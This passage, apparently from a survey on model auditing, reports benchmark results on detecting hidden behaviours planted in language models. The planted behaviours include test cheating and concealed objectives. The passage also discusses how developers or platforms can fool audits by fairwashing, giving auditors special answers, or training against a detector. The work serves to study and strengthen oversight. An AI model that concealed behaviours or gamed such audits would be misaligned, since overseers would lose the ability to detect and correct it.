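| A helper model writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

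The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder, and 15 with a helper model that wrote the first words of the answers.

The agent sometimes failed to use relevant features that the autoencoder identified. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. As with the human participants in the image experiments, evidence in an explanation did not guarantee detection. *AuditBench* also plants a behaviour in every model, so its success rates do not measure how often the agent would falsely report a planted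 behaviour in a model that has none.

Input attribution did better in a more controlled test. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, using a hidden rule that involved one to four of the fields. Some models learned a correct explanation of their rule, some a false one and some none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict further decisions. The table gives the auditor's accuracy, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

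| Tool | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP (a relative of LRP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the most effective method when it explained itself honestly, but only the two gradient-based methods reliably helped when it gave a false explanation or none. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a field belonged to the hidden rule, after controlling for the field's identity and value. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for the gradient, and at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed, including autoencoders. Those other tools mostly failed to separate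 the fields the model used from those it had only read.

The test favours input attribution because every hidden rule concerned a few labelled fields of the input, and a secret loyalty has no such field to highlight. The models were also small, and Zhong and colleagues gave the auditor randomly selected decisions, whereas a real auditor could choose the next question.

Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for one combination of training methods to 22.2% for another, with the same 14 behaviours. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with the same rules but a different training method. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and the new method largely repaired it. The researchers then tested the logit lens,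 which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose conversational ability had recovered most. Among 19 models from another collection, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

This comes close to a test of model stability, since the planted rule stayed the same while the tool's usefulness changed. But the retrained models also differed in their general abilities, so retraining was not a harmless change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

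*AuditBench* and *Pando* measure detection, but not whether a tool's output stays the same when someone rewords the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues' 16 repetitions measure how reliably the agent succeeds, which also depends on the questions it asks. Li and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff measured the stability of features, but on models without a planted objective. No published experiment appears to have measured both detection and stability on the same language models.

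## What auditors can verify, and how they could test both properties

If a lender refuses to let an auditor query its model, the auditor has to judge whether the lender's explanations are true using only a set of past decisions and the explanation given for each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many decisions this takes. For models with many features, the number is often far larger than any auditor could collect.

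### Checking explanations against past decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation of the decision on x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. An example is "the lender rejects applicants who earn 30,000 to 35,000 and have no savings". Gradient maps and LIME fit this pattern, with a linear rule and a small, usually unstated region. SHAP does not, because it is unclear what region or rule a SHAP map describes.

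Two quantities matter:

local loss = share of the real cases in R on which g and f disagree

coverage = share of all real cases that fall in R

The auditor wants to know how many explanations have a high local loss. Estimating the local loss of one explanation to within ten percentage points takes about 100 cases in that explanation's region. The auditor therefore needs about 10,000 decisions if the region covers 1% of applicants, and about a million if it covers 0.01%.

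Pooling weak evidence from many regions might seem to avoid this cost, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in general it does not. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of decisions is no more than

c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here λ is the smallest coverage of any explanation, ε is the error the auditor can accept, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of decisions needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The paper also describes a procedure that succeeds with a number roughly proportional to 1/λ, so coverage is the main factor in how many decisions such an audit requires. The lower limit is a worst case, and a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check.

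Coverage can be tiny even for simple data. Suppose a third of the data lies on each of three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The model outputs 1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. A provider explains the output at a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball around that point.

1. A large ball contains curved pieces of the spheres. A flat boundary cannot follow the curve between them, so the linear rule makes many mistakes.
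2. A small ball avoids this, but it contains only a small patch of each sphere. The surface of a sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so making a patch three times narrower divides its area by about 3^(d−1).
3. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the explanation either gets at least a sixth of the cases in its ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

With two features, the limit on coverage is one third. With 12 features, it is 1 in 177,147, so the auditor would need about 18 million decisions to expect 100 in the region. With the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, it is about 1 in 10³⁷⁴, but this figure exaggerates the difficulty because real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways.

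An auditor could ask the provider to state the region each explanation covers, then reject explanations that cover too few cases. But even an explanation that covers everyone and has no local loss can mislead. For example, the gradient map of the altered loan model is exact for every applicant but doesn't show the role of gender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

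Explanations are much more useful when the provider is truthful. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who can query a linear classifier and wants to know whether it uses a certain feature. Suppose the feature is neighbourhood, and changing it alone would reverse the decision for 1% of applicants. If the auditor tested random pairs of applicants who differed only in neighbourhood, they would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a reversal. With a counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that receives the other decision, they need only one query. For a linear classifier, the change from the original input to the nearest one is parallel to the weights, so neighbourhood changes only if its weight is not zero.

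This shortcut fails if the provider lies. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 3x₁ + x₂ is at least 10, where x₁ is income and x₂ is neighbourhood, and rejects someone at (2, 2). The nearest approved input is (2.6, 2.2), which is 0.63 away. The lender could instead report (2.67, 2), which is 0.67 away and makes neighbourhood look irrelevant. The model would approve the reported input if the auditor queried it, so the auditor would need further queries to discover the nearer one.

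### When the provider has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative uses of explanations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. They argue that explanations computed after the decision, including those from LIME and SHAP, are trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. In their view, a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation, so the bank can choose whichever defensible one suits it without falsifying anything.

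For a typical model trained on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for each person. SHAP scores also depend on the reference data. Suppose a model scores applicants as x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Both groups have an average income of 3, half the applicants are men, and a woman with an income of 2 asks why the bank refused her. If the bank uses all applicants as the reference, income scores −1 and gender −2. If it uses only women, income still scores −1 but gender scores 0.

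A regulator could fix the explanation method, its settings and the reference data in advance, but the bank would still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94% of test cases, but their SHAP maps could differ even where the predictions matched.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an auditor who can check the bank's explanations doesn't need them. Checking whether the explanations have anything to do with the model requires querying it, and an auditor who can query the model can test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women on a dataset of the auditor's choice.

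This is a convincing argument for ignoring explanations supplied by the provider, but a weaker one for ignoring maps that the auditor computes. To compare approval rates by gender, the auditor must first think of checking gender. A map scores every feature, so it might point to one that nobody suspected. The tests with planted cues gave only modest support for this possibility, but in *Pando* gradient-based scores helped an AI auditor even when models gave false explanations. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the auditor designs and runs them.

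### What more access makes possible

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its outputs. This exposes fewer secrets than access to the model's weights. The results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, as long as the provider gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

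Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have more than black-box access, and they distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, LIME, SHAP |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Stronger searches for failures |
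| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Gradient maps, study of circuits, searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a flaw to its source |

White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which a finite number of queries cannot do without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can only produce examples of the model adapting or not adapting. If no classifier the auditor tried could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt, provided the classifiers were good enough.

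Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or inviting them to work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements.

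Fuller access solves some of the problems that Bordt and colleagues describe. The auditor can choose the explanation method instead of relying on the provider's maps. With access to training data and code, the auditor can also retrain the model several times and measure how much its maps vary for harmless reasons. But even complete access does not make one explanation uniquely correct, and the auditor still has to confirm that the model under inspection is the one in use.

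### Detecting a false stand-in

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for fairwashing. Customers who suspect discrimination pool their records and the decisions they received. The company must then supply a simple stand-in model that explains those decisions, and the auditor checks where the stand-in's outputs differ from the company's actual decisions.

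Suppose the company approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The table shows two stand-ins that both match 90% of the decisions in each group.

| Stand-in | Men: approvals kept | Men: rejections reversed | Women: approvals kept | Women: rejections reversed | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 16 points |
| Fairwashed | 50 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 0 points |

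Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the honest stand-in from the fairwashed one, but the honest one keeps 90% of approvals and reverses 10% of rejections in both groups, while the fairwashed one's rates differ between groups. The detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures that difference with the KL divergence and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. The honest stand-in also understates the true gap of 20 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some understatement is unavoidable when the real model is unfair and the stand-in is imperfect, even if the stand-in's errors are equally common in both groups.

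Shamsabadi and colleagues then tested the detector against a company that knows about it and designs its stand-in to pass. On the COMPAS data, one real model had a gap of 0.214 between groups. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could pass with a stand-in that showed no gap at all. With the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust based on such results, but even at the 0.1 threshold the company could hide half of the unfairness. With a lower threshold, the company could hide less, but the auditor would risk falsely accusing a larger number of honest companies.

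The method assumes yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and a definition of fairness that requires equal approval rates. It also assumes that the auditor knows each customer's group and real decision. With that information, the auditor could calculate the 20-point gap without any stand-in, as Bordt and colleagues would recommend. The detector is useful for showing that the company's explanation is dishonest.

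### When the auditor gets special answers

A platform may answer the auditor differently from how it answers its users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who decides in advance which models would be plausible for the task and distrusts answers that don't fit any of them. If the platform knows which models the auditor considers plausible, it can always pass the audit by giving the answers of a plausible model that is also fair. Their proof assumes only that such a model exists. They argue that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness because the company knows what the auditor will compare.

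They propose that the auditor collect examples with known correct answers and keep them private. Suppose the platform approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 15% of its answers are wrong. It has to change 20 of the 200 answers to equalise the approval rates. If those 20 were as accurate as the rest, 17 become wrong and three become right, so the error rate rises to 22%. An auditor who tolerates an error rate of up to 20% will notice the change, but one who tolerates up to 25% will not.

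The auditor's examples also don't help if their correct answers show no gap between the groups. The best manipulation then never moves the platform's answers further from the correct ones, so under the theory the auditor has no chance of detecting it. The theory also assumes that an honest platform always counts as plausible and, to calculate the chance of detection, that all plausible models are equally likely. This is a hard case for the auditor because the platform can recognise every audit query and sees them all before answering.

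In experiments on census records and celebrity photographs, manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the alarm threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained and used up to 5,000 audit queries. The undetectable gap shrank towards zero for a model that recognised smiles. Some unfairness remained undetectable in the other three cases, because even good models make more mistakes on those tasks and the auditor must tolerate them.

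*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised) compares the audit answers with a second, trusted source that need not match them perfectly. It also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. These proofs give stronger guarantees, but regulation does not yet support them.

### What the law requires

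US law requires a creditor that refuses a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the regulation and its purpose as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. On this reading, a lender cannot satisfy the law with a stable but inaccurate explanation. But the requirement does not settle how to measure accuracy, and reasonable measures can conflict.

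Suppose a model starts each applicant's score at 0.1, adds 0.3 for a clean payment history, and adds 0.5 if the applicant has a high income, high savings or both. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 0.9. One explanation of that score names income, and another names payment history.

| Feature named | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.9 |
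| Payment history | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Income is the better explanation if the named feature should be enough to support the output, while payment history is better if removing the named feature should change the output. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask auditors to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the notice. When they applied this approach to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, they found that the purpose of the notices supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

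European law was less definite when Bordt and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. The EU's data protection regulation required companies to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the reviewers found no general right to an explanation. They read the draft AI Act as requiring transparency for high-risk systems but not clearly requiring explanations. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, although New York City already required bias audits of automated hiring tools.

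### One score for two properties

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose combining stability and faithfulness in a single trust score:

trust = ½ × robustness + ½ × fidelity

Robustness is close to 1 when random noise in the input barely changes the map. Fidelity depends on how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked features are set to their average values. The researchers tested the score on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, each with 83 features.

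XGBoost explained with SHAP had a robustness of 0.978, the highest of any combination, and a fidelity of 0.620, which gave it a trust score of 0.799. But some of the maps were all zeros. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny number to every score in a map and rescaled it, so an all-zero map gave all 83 features the same importance. Constant maps like these score high on robustness. They report the problem and warn that the trust score needs care when a model is overconfident, but this combination still scored higher than SHAP on a neural network, which got 0.729.

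The fidelity formula makes matters worse:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| ÷ |f(x)|

The paper describes a fidelity value near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but its formula gives the opposite result. Fidelity is 0.11 if removing the top feature lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, and 1 if removing it changes nothing. An explanation that ranked irrelevant features first would therefore get the best score.

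Even with a corrected formula, the average can hide a low score on one property. A constant map with robustness of 1 and fidelity of 0.2 averages 0.6, the same as a map that scores 0.6 on both. Reporting the lower of the two numbers would expose the constant map, but both numbers would still describe a single model. In the altered loan model, the gradient map never changes, and replacing income with its average while leaving taxes alone changes the output enormously. The map would therefore score well on stability and corrected fidelity while hiding the role of gender.

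### A test that reports false alarms and detection

An auditor needs to know how often a method raises an alarm about a sound model and how often it catches a flawed one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretations used to evaluate models should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Planted flaws make an explanation falsifiable, because the tester knows the right answer. Harmless changes show whether the result is reproducible. A joint test could combine them as follows:

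1. Write down which changes count as harmless, such as retraining from a new random start or altering an input too faintly for anyone to see.
2. Train many clean models and many with a planted flaw, such as a hidden use of neighbourhood. Match their predictions on ordinary data so that the outputs alone don't reveal the flaw, and confirm by direct tests that only the flawed models use it.
3. Fix the explanation method, its settings and a rule for raising an alarm. The rule might be that neighbourhood receives more than 40% of the importance.
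4. Apply the rule to models that played no part in choosing it. Make the harmless changes to the clean models and count the false alarms. Make the same changes to the flawed models and count the detections.
5. Report both rates, the number of models behind each, and the results for each kind of flaw.

A constant map would produce no false alarms and no detections, and a random map would produce both at the same rate. Pulling every map halfway towards (0.5, 0.5) would not change the false alarm rate or the detection rate if the auditor adjusted the threshold to match.

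Two studies have already run parts of this test. Adebayo and colleagues measured the response to a known cue separately from false alarms, and Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier to judge explanations from models it had never seen. Scoring explanations by a classifier's accuracy also lets auditors compare different kinds of explanation. For a planted square, the classifier was 89% accurate with lists of influential training examples and 80% accurate with heatmaps. Neither study matched the models' predictions or searched for the worst harmless change.

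The number of clean models tested also limits how precisely auditors can estimate the false-alarm rate. Cardozo and colleagues used 30 in their final test. If none of 30 clean models raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a single alarm.

### How many alarms are correct

Even a test with good detection and false-alarm rates can produce mostly false alarms when few models have been altered. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 models, of which developers have altered 2%, using a test that detects 80% of altered models and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered ones.

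| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not altered | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are correct, or about 14%. In general, if p is the share of models that developers have altered,

share of alarms that are correct = (detection × p) ÷ [detection × p + false alarms × (1 − p)]

An alarm still raises the probability that a model is altered from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62%. Stability under harmless changes therefore matters a great deal to a regulator who screens many models, provided detection does not get worse. The share of correct alarms also depends on which models the regulator examines. If other evidence had narrowed the search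 to models with a 30% chance of being altered, 77% of alarms would be correct.

The regulator could also require that two different explanation methods both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, detection would fall to 64%, false alarms would fall to 1%, and 57% of alarms would be correct. But the errors may not be independent. When Heo and colleagues altered one network to falsify its Grad-CAM maps, most of its gradient maps became misleading too.

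### A developer who prepares for the test

The 80% detection rate comes from flaws that researchers planted, usually without trying to evade the test. A developer who can run the test privately will submit only a model that passes. If each altered version has an independent 20% chance of passing, a developer who makes ten has an 89% chance that at least one will pass. Training directly against the explanation method, as Heo and colleagues did, could be quicker.

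Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' result suggests keeping part of the test secret, such as the planted flaws, the inputs or the exact alarm rule. The regulator could also pay a separate team to build models that evade the test, then report the detection rate on those models. That rate would be more relevant to auditing a dishonest developer, but it would still depend on the team's skill and budget. The test would also need regular updates, because developers could use published results to prepare for it.

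If adaptation cut detection from 80% to 20% in the regulator's example, only 4 of 102 alarms would be correct. A model that passed would have a 1.8% chance of being altered, barely lower than the 2% before the test.
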